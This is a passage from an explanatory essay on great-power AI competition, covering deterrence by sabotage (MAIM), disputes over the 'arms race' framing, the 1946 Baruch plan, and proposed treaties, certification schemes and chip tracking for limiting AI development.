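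Mueller, Mazarr and their RAND colleague Iskander Rehman replied in March 2025. They doubted the threat was credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI facilities in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. They also saw little reason for a country determined to race to stop, since it would lose its program whether it stopped or was attacked.

A simple calculation shows how strong this second objection is. Suppose that a program costs 10% of what superintelligence would be worth to the country that built it, and compare racing with a world in which nobody builds it. If sabotage only ends the program, racing is worthwhile unless the rival has more than a 90% chance of stopping it. If the attack also does further harm equal to the full value of superintelligence, a chance above 45% is enough to deter the country from racing, but that further harm could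 also turn the sabotage into a war.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answered that sabotage could be useful without stopping a program. It would show the racing state how far its rival was prepared to go, force it to spend money on defenses, and push it toward less dangerous methods. They also argued that critics were blaming MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would create. Since states would be tempted to sabotage each other anyway, they thought it would be better to agree on warnings, inspections and gradually escalating responses.

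That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the alternative is calm, but it does not settle whether openly planning for sabotage would make the temptation easier to control. Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. The Cold War did not become open war because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM requires both sides to stay ready to strike first. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that their scheme relies on preemption instead of retaliation, but they regard the comparison with nuclear weapons mainly as a teaching aid.

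Much then depends on whether a government could tell when to act. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit long concerned with superintelligence, describes changes the scheme would need in order to deter. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states would find it harder to observe each other's progress than MAIM's proponents admit. For Hendrycks and Khoja, the clearest trigger for action is a large fleet of AI systems that develops the next generation of AI entirely on its own. They say most projections put superintelligence months or years after that point, which would leave time to respond.

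They add that a red line can work without being precise. The United States has never specified exactly which cyberattack on its infrastructure would bring a nuclear response, and nobody has taken down its power grid. But everyone would notice a nationwide blackout, while outsiders might not notice a change in how a laboratory does its research. Doubt about how a government will respond is less of a problem than doubt about whether a rival has crossed the line.

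Better security for AI projects could make the scheme more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if they became very resistant to cyberattacks and other covert sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore want states to avoid hardening their AI projects in ways that rivals would see as a drastic escalation.

Fearon's argument weakens one of the two main reasons for sabotage. If a rival with superintelligence still could not conquer a nuclear power, that power would have less need to bomb the rival's data centers. The other reason is that the builder of a superintelligence might lose control of it, which would endanger every country. Fearon says he has no considered view on AI systems that act for themselves, so his chapter does not address this reason.

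Mazarr instead proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, watch each other closely, keep investing, and make their societies harder to disrupt. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many uneven steps, with no single moment at which one country could seize control. His plan is much less provocative than MAIM, but it depends on that forecast, and he concedes that a sudden breakthrough could again tempt countries to strike. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also put resilience first in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They want the United States to prepare for whatever course AI takes, without trying to win the race or slow it down.

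The dispute over resilience depends on whether a heavily defended data center is more like a protected missile or a missile shield. Nuclear strategists generally thought that protecting missiles made the Cold War safer because it reduced the gain from striking first, but that protecting cities against missiles could upset the balance. If superintelligence would let its owner dominate everyone else, the data center is more like a missile shield. If Fearon is right, it is more like a protected missile, and defending it removes a temptation to attack. In any case, Mueller doubts that the United States could easily leave its AI industry vulnerable on purpose, since the industry is large, has many duplicate facilities, and belongs mostly to private companies.

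## Whether "arms race" is the right description

Proposals to deter or sabotage a rival's AI projects usually assume that the rival is racing, as headlines have for years. In November 2018, Zwetsloot, Toner and Ding noted in their *Foreign Affairs* essay *Beyond The AI Arms Race* that Google had fewer than 300 results for "AI arms race" before 2016 and more than 50,000 by the time they wrote. The phrase gave scholars of war an obvious reason to be heard on AI. Yet several of the scholars who built AI governance as a field have argued against using it loosely or at all. Some think it is inaccurate, and others worry that repeating it could cause an arms race.

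### Why states might race

The case for calling AI competition an "arms race" starts from anarchy, the absence of any authority above states. *Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that proposed deterrence by sabotage, argues that states have to look after their own strength, and that AI could become a main source of economic and military power. They may therefore compete for it even if none wants to dominate the others.

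Lewis Fry Richardson, a British scientist who studied the causes of war, developed the classic model of how each side's spending in such competition drives up the other's. In a simplified version, each country wants to spend an amount *g* for reasons of its own, plus *k* times whatever its rival spends. Two identical countries settle at *g*/(1 − *k*) each. If *g* is $10 billion, each spends $10 billion when *k* is 0, $20 billion when it is 0.5 and $100 billion when it is 0.9. If *k* is 1 or more, spending never settles.

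Armies seem to react to what they see others do with AI. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) says that after drones proved decisive in Ukraine, militaries elsewhere moved money into autonomous systems and drone defenses. It adds that whether this spending is destabilizing depends on how AI changes the balance of military power.

Michael Horowitz wrote in *The Algorithms of August* (2018) that an AI arms race was coming, though probably not as a two-way contest between the United States and China. Because AI has so many uses, he expected many races, with countries and sometimes violent groups developing their own algorithms. This forecast is reasonable, but it stretches the term, because "arms race" no longer describes anything unusual if it applies to every army that adopts useful software.

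### Putin and the schoolchildren

In September 2017, Vladimir Putin said that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. The Associated Press picked up the remark, and national security experts took it seriously. Dafoe told Wiblin and Harris the following year that Putin was on television giving Russian students feedback on their science projects, and that the remark was neither official policy nor a summary of a military report. Putin seems to have improvised it. He also praised work on space travel and materials science, though his comment on AI was the most emphatic. According to Dafoe, Putin went on to say that Russia would share its AI with the world because a race would be dangerous, but few people heard about that part.

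Dafoe argued that a government that does not think AI is strategically important still has to worry if it believes a rival thinks so, because the rival may take risks to get ahead. Talk of a race can therefore make a race more likely.

How much the talk matters depends on which of Jervis's two games the governments are playing. In a stag hunt, suppose a government will race only if it thinks its rival is more than 40% likely to race. A headline that raises its estimate from 30% to 50% would start it racing, and the rival would then have real evidence of a race to react to. In a prisoner's dilemma, both governments would race whatever anyone said, so more careful language would achieve little. Dafoe's warning is therefore most useful if the governments' first choice is a world in which nobody races.

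In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh examined the dangers of race rhetoric as well as those of an actual race. Both could encourage developers to cut corners and make conflict more likely. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh accepted that the rhetoric reflected real changes, such as companies competing for a small pool of researchers and China's ambition to lead the world in AI. But they wanted researchers to find other ways of describing the rush to develop AI that would encourage cooperation.

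This leaves scholars of races, Dafoe included, in an awkward position, since they cannot warn about a race without talking about one.

### Exaggerating the rival

In a milder version of the problem, people who expect a race tend to overestimate the other side. The *Foreign Affairs* essay reviewed *AI Superpowers*, in which the investor Kai-Fu Lee predicted that China would soon match or overtake the United States. Zwetsloot and colleagues thought Lee knew the Chinese technology industry well but overstated its prospects.

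Lee had called China the "Saudi Arabia of data". The reviewers replied that data is less like oil, because a data set is mostly useful for answering questions about what it covers. Records of what Chinese consumers read and buy may help to sell them things, but it is far from clear that they would help an army. The reviewers also doubted that state funding showed China's strength. Analysts had cited a $150 billion semiconductor fund, but it had invested only $12 billion since 2014, while Samsung had invested nearly $27 billion in its semiconductor business in 2017 alone.

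The essay quotes a 2017 forecast by Eric Schmidt that China would catch up with the United States in AI by 2020 and be ahead by 2025. The forecast was wrong about the most advanced models, where the United States still led in 2026. Such a forecast can do damage before anyone can check it. Zwetsloot and colleagues feared that a Cold War mindset would lead armies to field accident-prone weapons too early. They were not asking the United States to stop competing, however, and they favored funding basic research and stopping illicit transfers of technology.

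### Counting the money

Paul Scharre objected to the phrase "arms race" as inaccurate. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre (2021) used Michael Wallace's 1979 definition, in which two or more comparable rivals increase their military spending abnormally fast because of each other, not because of pressures at home. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation. In an arms race it exceeds 10 percent and can reach 20 or 25.

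By one estimate, the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7% of its budget. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Scharre cited a figure of about 1%, which was also some years old, and said, "That's not an arms race. That's not even a priority."

These figures show that AI was a small part of military spending, but Wallace's test concerns growth. If AI takes up 0.7% of a budget, doubling it in one year raises total spending by only 0.7%, so the test would miss even an intense contest in AI. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that the Pentagon's budget request for AI alone rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. That is about 31% a year before adjusting for inflation, above Wallace's threshold. But budgets for a promising new technology often grow quickly from a small base, with or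 without a rival. The figures are also unreliable, since an estimate of $5 billion for 2020 and a request of $800 million for 2021 can hardly cover the same things, and Scharre says that the Pentagon itself has no good figure.

Scharre preferred the term "security dilemma" to "arms race", but he still saw a danger. He worried that armies would automate more and more decisions to keep up with each other until commanders lost control of the pace of war. Automated trading has contributed to sudden crashes in financial markets, but regulators can halt trading, while nobody has that power over two armies.

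He also feared that belief in a race would lead militaries to skip tests, which they sometimes do even without one. While developing the V-22 Osprey aircraft, the Pentagon ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of an airflow problem that later caused a crash, killing 19 people. The program manager blamed a funding deadline.

### Inventing a technology and spreading it

Jeffrey Ding argues that people who talk about a race are wrong about what counts as winning. In his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, he disputes a common view that a country rises by dominating industries based on new technology while they are growing fastest and collecting the profits of being first.

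Ding argues that this misses how general-purpose technologies work. A technology such as electricity adds little to an economy until many industries have adopted it, which takes decades because factories have to be rebuilt and workers retrained. Edison opened his first power station in 1882, but electric motors did not supply half of the power in American factories until about 1920. Other countries can copy an invention much faster than that, so the lasting advantage goes to the country that spreads the technology most widely. Ding thinks this depends heavily on training many ordinary engineers and connecting them with researchers, more than on having a few brilliant people.

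One of his cases is the period from about 1870 to 1914, when Britain lost its economic lead to the United States. Germany dominated one new industry, making most of the world's synthetic dyes, and its chemists were among the best anywhere. If dominating new industries were decisive, Germany would probably have overtaken Britain. By the economist Angus Maddison's estimates, American income per person went from 77% of Britain's in 1870 to 108% in 1913, while Germany's went from 58% to 74%.

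Ding attributes much of the American success to machine tools, which cut metal precisely enough to make interchangeable parts. Their use spread from gunmaking to sewing machines, bicycles and eventually cars. Europe still led in much of science, but American technical schools and land-grant colleges trained many mechanical engineers. Professional societies also standardized parts and methods so that skills learned in one industry were useful in another.

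Germany did not overtake Britain despite its commanding lead in dyes, so the case is persuasive that such a lead did not matter much. It is less conclusive about what did matter, because the United States also had a huge home market, plentiful resources and high wages that gave employers a reason to buy machines, and Germany was catching up too. Figures that Scharre cites support the broader point that countries fall behind economically when they fail to adopt new technology. Between 1830 and 1890, output per person more than doubled in Britain and Germany but grew by only 7% in Russia, which was slow to industrialize.

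Ding applied similar reasoning to China. In a 2018 report, he gave China 17 points on an index of AI potential and the United States 33. He has since argued that common measures of Chinese strength, such as patents and papers, capture invention, and that China is much weaker at getting new technology into ordinary businesses. Scharre now takes a similar view of armies, telling 80,000 Hours that a lead of six to twelve months for American AI companies makes no difference to a military that is five or ten years behind in using AI.

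Ding's theory is about economic power over decades, and it is weakest where change is fast. Software spreads faster than machine tools, and AI can help build better AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) takes seriously the possibility that such feedback could quickly give one state a decisive advantage. Being first would then matter a great deal, and the history of electricity would be a poor guide. Ding's argument holds if new models still can't add much to a country's power until organizations have slowly adopted them.

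### What the race story is used for

By 2025 the dispute was also about whose interests the "arms race" description served. Transformer traces how American technology companies have used the threat of China to argue for military contracts and against regulation. In 2017, OpenAI's Sam Altman reportedly told intelligence officials that China had begun a "Manhattan Project" for AGI and that OpenAI needed billions in government money. One official later concluded that the claim about China was a sales pitch. OpenAI's comments on the Trump administration's AI plan mention China more than 30 times and tie every proposal to China.

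*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) calls the result a "Regulation Sacrifice". It cites Senator Ted Cruz, who said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it without burdening developers with European-style rules. The paper argues that such rhetoric weakens rules at home and reduces international initiatives to unenforceable statements of principle.

A claim can be true even if people profit from it, and Transformer accepts that some of those people believe it. A better reason for caution is that people use the same claim to support opposite policies, so a government can't choose between them just by knowing that there is a race. Anthropic wants tighter limits on chip exports so that China falls further behind, while Nvidia argues that America wins by selling its technology to the world.

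The network around the Oxford group produced early warnings about race talk, but it also helped to produce a US policy for staying ahead. Jason Matheny, one of the people behind the Biden administration's 2022 chip controls, had done research at FHI. Transformer, whose main funder is Open Philanthropy, lists RAND and Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), both of which Open Philanthropy supported, among the organizations that shaped the administration's thinking.

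There is some evidence that talk of a race affects China. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at New America, was in Shanghai in 2025 when the American plan came out. The plan's first line declared that the United States was in a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant at a meeting there said this language made things very hard for people in China who wanted safety rules. This is one person's remark, but it describes the mechanism Dafoe had in mind.

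Sir Lawrence Freedman, a well-known strategist and historian of war, contributed to an anthology from Cambridge's Bennett School (2026) that challenges the arms race metaphor. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* summarizes the anthology's warning as less about whether the phrase is accurate than about how using it could bring about an arms race.

### Ferguson's two races

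The historian Niall Ferguson thinks the race has already begun. His *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026) describes two "barely controlled" races, one among a handful of companies and the other between the United States and China. He points to the White House's stated aim of "global AI dominance", the Pentagon's plan for an "AI-first" force and Anthropic's call to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. He compares the present to 1945–49, when only the United States had the atomic bomb, and fears that China might try to take control of Taiwan's chip industry before falling further behind.

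Ferguson concludes that the United States and China need détente, so someone can believe in the race without wanting to win it at any cost. But most of his evidence is American. For China, he mainly infers that a government in its position must feel insecure, and cites an article by its state security chief about guarding against risks from new technology. Fear of a rival would give China a reason to race, but this evidence doesn't show that it has a program comparable to the Soviet bomb program of the late 1940s.

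Evidence about China's plans, however, suggests that it is not racing to build AGI. According to Transformer, China's main AI strategy, AI+, never mentions AGI or superintelligence and concentrates on getting AI into ordinary industries, much as Ding would recommend. The five-year plan published in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. Some Chinese companies do want to build AGI, but they have far less money than American companies. Zhipu AI had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. A passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) concludes that the real race to AGI is mostly among American companies.

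Rendall and colleagues also judge that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence, and they want the United States to avoid provoking it. A race could end in defeat or war, as earlier arms races could, but it could also end with neither country in control of what it had built. Talk of winning tends to obscure the two countries' common interest in avoiding that loss of control.

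### How to recognize a race

In Richardson's model, one way to tell whether two countries are reacting to each other is to see what happens when one changes its spending for reasons of its own. Spending levels alone don't show this, because two countries that each spend $20 billion might be spending half of it in reaction to the other, or might each simply want to spend $20 billion. Suppose half is a reaction (*k* is 0.5), and a stock market crash cuts the amount that one country wants to spend anyway from $10 billion to $5 billion. Its rival's spending then falls too, from $20 billion to about $16.7 billion. If neither country is reacting to the other (*k* is 0), the rival still spends $20 billion after the crash.

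Spending is only one place to look:

| Evidence | In a race | In ordinary competition | The record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military AI budgets | Each side's budget follows the other's | Budgets follow what the technology can do | Rapid growth at the Pentagon, from a small base |
| Computing power | The state gathers it for one project | Companies and industries use it as they like | China has made no concerted move to centralize it |
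| Goals | Reaching a particular capability first | Using AI widely | American officials disagree; China's plan favors wide use |
| Treatment of the rival | Accepting costs to slow it down | Trying to do better oneself | The United States has restricted chip exports since 2022 |

On this evidence, the United States is behaving more like a racer than China is. Secrecy limits confidence in this comparison, since a government could hide an AI project more easily than a fleet of battleships. The chip controls also make China's behavior harder to interpret. A country that has lost access to foreign chips has good reason to build its own, whatever it thinks about AGI, and officials in Washington who expect a race could easily take that effort as proof that China is racing.

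## Whether states can agree to limit AI

If the United States and China are not yet in an all-out race, they may still have time to agree on limits. Scholars of international institutions study when rivals keep agreements that nobody can force them to keep. They draw much of their answer from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which players who expect to meet many times can cooperate as long as the other side does and retaliate if it cheats. Each player must then weigh the gain from cheating now against the cooperation it would lose later.

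Suppose two states have agreed to limit a weapon. Each gets a benefit of 3 a year while both comply, and 1 a year if the agreement collapses. A state that cheats gets 5 a year until the other finds out and the agreement collapses. If both states value a benefit next year at 90% of the same benefit this year, complying forever is worth 30. Cheating is worth only 14 if the other state finds out after a year, and it is worth more than complying only if the cheater can hide it for seven years or more.

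Suppose that a year of cheating might also put the cheater so far ahead that the other state can never retaliate. The cheater would then keep getting 5 a year. If the chance of that is above 44%, cheating is the better choice even though the other side finds out within a year. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, warn that advanced AI may give a cheater such a lead, and that the usual reliance on retaliation could therefore fail.

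In 2019 Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote that international norms or institutions for AI would need a shared definition of the problem, agreement on where to draw the lines, technical means to monitor those lines, and the political means to punish violators credibly. They added that even these would not guarantee success. In the example above, monitoring determines how long a cheater can hide and punishment determines what it loses afterward, but neither is much use until governments have agreed on what counts as cheating.

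### The attempt to control the atom

In 1946, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, influential people in its government seriously considered giving them up. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) studied this episode for lessons about technologies such as AI.

The United Nations had just created an Atomic Energy Commission. To prepare an American proposal, a committee under Dean Acheson of the State Department turned to a group of consultants that included David Lilienthal, a former head of a public power company, and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. The consultants concluded that inspections alone would not work. Power stations and bombs could use much of the same material and equipment, so inspectors and governments would argue endlessly about what a plant was for.

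The consultants therefore wanted an international authority to own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant. It would spread these plants among several countries so that no country would have a large head start if the arrangement collapsed and governments seized the plants on their soil. According to a history from Los Alamos National Laboratory, the plan relied more on openness and cooperation than on immediate punishment.

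President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal, largely because Congress would accept him. Baruch made important changes to it, partly because he did not want to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's plan. He told the UN commission on June 14, "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams, 2005). Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a rival plan.

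| | Acheson-Lilienthal | Baruch | Gromyko |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous activities | An international authority runs them and owns the mines | An international authority runs them, but private companies do the mining | States agree not to make or use atomic weapons |
| American bombs | The US hands them over in stages | The US hands them over in stages, after a survey of Soviet resources | The US destroys them within three months |
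| Violations | Openness gives other states warning | Swift punishment, with no veto in the Security Council | Each country's own laws set the penalties, and the veto remains |

The most dangerous difference between the plans was the order of their steps. Under Baruch's plan, the United States could have learned about Soviet uranium and then walked away. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, objected that it required the Soviet Union to reveal its only two cards before the Americans decided whether to keep playing. Gromyko's plan put the risk on the United States, which would have destroyed its bombs with little assurance that the Soviet Union was not building any. This was a commitment problem, because whichever state moved first would have had to rely on the other's promise.

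Baruch concentrated on abolishing the veto, which probably mattered less. As Wallace pointed out, if a country broke the treaty, the others could respond however they liked, even by going to war.

In December the American plan received ten votes, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. By then both superpowers were negotiating mainly for propaganda. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. The commission closed in 1952, and the much weaker International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) followed in 1957, as the forum post *you need to know about the baruch plan* recounts.

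Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have saved the plan. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have looked to Stalin like a threat to his country's survival. Many American officials also saw little need for a deal, because they expected their lead to last. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, thought the Soviet Union lacked the industry and good uranium it needed, although two senior science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. The officials' mistake is the most useful part of this history for AI, because a government that overestimates its lead will undervalue an agreement.

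The episode is only one case, and most of the differences between nuclear weapons and AI make agreement on AI harder. Private companies lead AI development, and businesses everywhere already use AI. Outsiders can detect nuclear tests and missile deployments more easily than a new AI system. Extra warheads add little once a country can retaliate after any attack, whereas nobody knows of a point at which better AI would stop being worth having. AI has had no event like Hiroshima to make its danger plain. In 2021 Zaidi and Dafoe took some comfort that the great powers' interests clashed less than in 1946, but the rivalry between the United States and China has made that less reassuring.

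### A club, a cap or a monopoly

Emery-Xu and colleagues compare three kinds of agreement that might govern military AI. The one with the best historical record is "NPT+", a club modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A few powers would keep the most advanced AI, agree on norms for using it, and stop it from spreading. In return, other countries would get some of the benefits, perhaps through online services that let them use a model without possessing it.

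A club makes monitoring easier, because officials can track chips that cross borders without looking inside a rival's laboratories. It also weakens the incentive to cheat, since the tenth country to get a powerful weapon upsets the balance much less than the first. But the members can keep racing each other. The United States and the Soviet Union were able to limit their warheads because each already had enough to retaliate. If a more powerful AI system is always worth some extra risk, the members have no similar stopping point, and the club leaves the most dangerous competition in place. Clubs also tend to weaken as companies look for customers and excluded countries protest. The strict Western export controls of the Cold War, for example, gave way to a looser arrangement once the Soviet threat was gone.

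A verified cap would apply to the great powers too. They might agree, for example, not to train any AI model with more than a certain amount of computing power. This would address the race directly, but inspectors would have to discover a violation early enough for other states to stop it. Each government would also want to know how far ahead of or behind its rivals it would be if the agreement collapsed.

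Computing power is easier to check than a developer's intentions. But a developer could evade a cap on computing power by using fewer chips for longer or spreading the work over several sites, and better algorithms would let developers do more under the same cap every year. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given result in computer vision halves every six months. At that rate, a developer could stay within a fixed cap and, after two years, build a system that would originally have needed 16 times the permitted computing power.

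They find no clear case in which great powers accepted verified limits on developing a powerful weapon that had no substitute. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 does not qualify, because nuclear weapons were a better deterrent and the treaty had no provisions for verification. The Soviet Union later violated it. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which Zwetsloot and Dafoe had cited as an encouraging precedent, limited defenses that would not have worked well. The United States withdrew from the treaty once missile defenses looked more promising.

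Emery-Xu and colleagues list about forty arms control treaties since 1868. Great powers accepted demanding inspections under at least two of them, the 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Given the qualification about substitutes, neither treaty refutes the claim, because in both cases the great powers had other weapons to fall back on. But the treaties do show that great powers will sometimes admit inspectors. The bigger obstacle to a cap on AI may be what they would have to give up, rather than the inspections.

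The third option, an international monopoly, revives the Acheson-Lilienthal plan. One international body would develop the most advanced AI and control the chips needed to build it. Inspectors would not have to work out what a large private or national computing cluster was for, because none would be allowed. The race would end, but every country would have to trust that the body would not seize power or fall under one member's control.

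Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest placing the data centers where the great powers could destroy them, or requiring digital keys from several governments before a large training run could start. The second idea is less provocative, but the governments would have to trust the equipment. Engineers might have to reveal how it worked, which would also help anyone who wanted to tamper with it. The leading country would still have to give up its lead, as the United States would have had to do in 1946. Emery-Xu and colleagues consider the club the most feasible of the three, but think it is too early to tell which would work best.

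### Certifying countries

Trager had already helped design a more modest regime that leaves out military AI. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries, not companies, by checking whether their regulators met common minimum standards. Existing bodies do much the same for aviation safety and money laundering controls. National regulators would inspect the companies, so labs would not have to admit foreign inspectors who might steal their secrets.

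Certified countries would refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified ones, and could also refuse to sell them advanced chips. Sanctions usually suffer from a collective action problem, since each government would prefer that others bear the cost. Trager and colleagues propose making enforcement a condition of certification. A country that kept trading freely with an uncertified one could lose its own certificate, so governments would have to coordinate to let a violator go unpunished.

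Certification is a clever solution for small and medium-sized countries, but excluding American or Chinese AI would be so expensive that the threat might not be credible. Customs officers would also struggle to tell which AI system had helped to design a machine part. The rules would not cover AI built under a government's direct authority for military or intelligence purposes, so a government could move a dangerous project into its defense ministry. Emery-Xu and colleagues, including Trager, accept that certification would not stop a military race.

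### The arms control dead zone

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the 2025 collection by Kreps and colleagues, explain why military AI is hard to inspect. Arms control inspectors need to see enough to catch cheating without exposing the host's other secrets. That is possible for nuclear power because an inspector at a reactor learns very little about a country's tanks or aircraft. The same AI software, however, might plan deliveries for a shop or attacks by a swarm of drones, and checking it could reveal algorithms, training data and the way an army fights. Vaynman and Volpe call this the "dead zone" for arms control and reject proposals for an "IAEA for AI".

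The argument is strong, but it overstates the contrast with nuclear technology. Zaidi and Dafoe found that the same trade-off between openness and security helped defeat the plans of 1946. The IAEA later succeeded mainly with countries that had no nuclear weapons, many of which relied on a great power for protection. The prospects for inspection therefore depend on which countries are inspected as well as on the technology.

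The two teams also disagree about whether AI has chokepoints. Vaynman and Volpe say it doesn't, and note that the Chinese company DeepSeek built competitive models despite American chip controls. Emery-Xu and colleagues point to ASML, a Dutch company that is the only maker of the machines needed for the most advanced chips. The teams are partly discussing different problems. Counting chips could help limit who trains the largest models, and would reveal fewer secrets than reading the code, but it cannot show what an army does with a model it already has.

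Vaynman and Volpe propose that states keep weapons that use AI recognizable as weapons, instead of trying to limit AI itself. A crewless warship needs no cabins and could pass for a cargo ship, but governments can make military and civilian versions easier to tell apart. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed their long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s the missiles were in remote underground silos, while the space rockets still stood in the open.

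Vaynman and Volpe propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would require similar distinctions between military and civilian AI. Military systems might have to use special chips, run on separate networks, carry digital watermarks, or explain their decisions in ways people can check. Countries outside the cartel would have to accept the same rules to buy advanced military AI from its members. Companies would join to win government contracts and avoid being shut out of markets. American chemical companies had a similar reason to support the Chemical Weapons Convention, since they could have lost up to $600 million a year if the United States had stayed out.

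The cartel would ease the security dilemma by making it harder to mistake a civilian program for a military one, but it would not limit how powerful AI became or how fast anyone developed it. A cheater could also leave off the watermarks, and the audits needed to catch this could bring back the problem of exposing secrets. The rocket example is of limited help too. Armies put missiles in silos to protect them, and this distinguished them from civilian rockets only as a side effect, whereas an army may gain an advantage by disguising its AI.

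Vaynman and Volpe admit that their plan would work only under demanding conditions. Being first to AGI must not let a state eliminate its rivals, disguising weapons must not bring a large or lasting advantage, and the rules must not expose sensitive company information. The cartel they propose is therefore better suited to a long competition between rough equals than to a race that one violation could decide.

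### Two tests in November 2026

On November 9, 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The agreement sets no deadlines or common risk limits, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it.

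By Zwetsloot and Dafoe's standards, the signatories agreed there was a problem but did not set clear limits. The promise to test applies only "where appropriate," which leaves so much room for judgment that a violation would be hard to prove, let alone punish. The alerts could be more useful, though companies have an obvious reason to keep quiet about embarrassing incidents.

The mixture of states and companies resembles Vaynman and Volpe's cartel, but their cartel depends on the leading powers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft are American, but they can't make promises on behalf of the Pentagon. Google had signed the White House accord in September, so its absence does not mean that it rejects every safety commitment. Google's choices fit Vaynman and Volpe's view that companies respond to governments that can offer them contracts and close markets to them, but one company's choices are weak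 evidence.

An agreement that starts with few states can still grow. The international body against money laundering began with the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, and now has 40 members. But the G7 includes the United States, and the Paris signatories have much less economic power to make others join.

Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). The deadline is short but not absurd. In 1946 the UN's atomic commission held a vote less than a year after its creation, although the vote settled nothing. In 2023 Trager and colleagues wanted governments to agree on the structure of the proposed certification body within six months of a summit and work out the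 standards separately.

The UN's record on arms control is less encouraging. Its main disarmament forum and that forum's predecessors produced a major treaty every few years for decades, but Emery-Xu and colleagues noted in 2024 that it had produced none for more than 25 years. Since 1946, great powers have also found independent oversight the hardest part of arms control to accept. If the United States and China wanted a body to certify civilian AI, a year might be enough to set one up, but verified limits on their military AI would have no clear precedent, however long they took to negotiate.

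Governments could, however, start tracking advanced chips before they agree on anything else. Trager and colleagues suggested exploring a registry that would record who owns each chip. Emery-Xu and colleagues think such tracking would be useful for a club, a cap or a monopoly, because it would make secret projects harder to build and reduce the need for more intrusive inspections later.

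## The dispute over evidence and speculation

Nobody has tried to enforce an AI treaty against a great power, so nobody knows whether chip registries or inspections would work. Much research on AI governance has this problem because it concerns machines that do not exist yet and crises without precedent. Empirical political scientists prefer to study things that have already happened.

Dafoe told Wiblin and Harris in 2018 that almost all the political scientists he had spoken to thought the subject was important, but that it posed "methodological challenges to what some branches of political science prefer". It is hard to get numbers about the future, and harder to run experiments on it. He concluded that the question should guide the method, and that scholars should study the important questions even when others are easier to study.

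Dafoe had himself worked on statistical causal inference, whose methods he was asking others to give lower priority. In *Honor and War* (2016), he and Devin Caughey compared US presidents raised in the South with other presidents to see whether a culture of honor affects how leaders handle conflict. International disputes under the southerners were about twice as likely to involve force. The comparison was possible because the United States has had dozens of presidents, but researchers have no similar set of countries that have built AGI to compare.

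### What political scientists count as evidence

Many of the discipline's favorite methods treat past events as something close to an experiment. An instrumental variable, for example, affects the outcome only by changing the suspected cause. To study how turnout affects elections, a researcher might use rain, which keeps some voters at home but ideally does not change whom the others prefer. In a shift-share design, researchers take a broad shock, such as a rise in imports, and test whether politics changed more in the districts most exposed to it. *Shift-Share Designs in Political Science* (2026) lists 35 articles in political science journals that use this design, 29 of them from the last five years.

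Political scientists mostly use the design as economists do, and economics journals reward this kind of work. According to *Causal Claims in Economics* (2025), the average share of a paper's claims that rested on causal methods rose from 7.7% in 1990 to 31.7% in 2020. Papers with twice as many such claims were about 12% more likely to appear in one of the top five journals. The figures cover only economics, but a young political scientist who read them would see little reason to write scenarios.

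Careful methods also fail. *How Much Should We Trust Instrumental Variable Estimates in Political Science?* (2023) replicated 67 articles and found that many had overstated how strongly the instrument affected the supposed cause. The main advantage of working with past data is that other people can rerun the analysis and find such mistakes, which nobody can do with a scenario set in 2035.

### The case against speculation

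Scenarios are hard to prove wrong. One warning is that better sensors could expose missile submarines and make nuclear war more likely. Even after decades without a nuclear war, people who gave the warning could say that countermeasures worked or that the world was lucky, and skeptics could say that the danger was never real.

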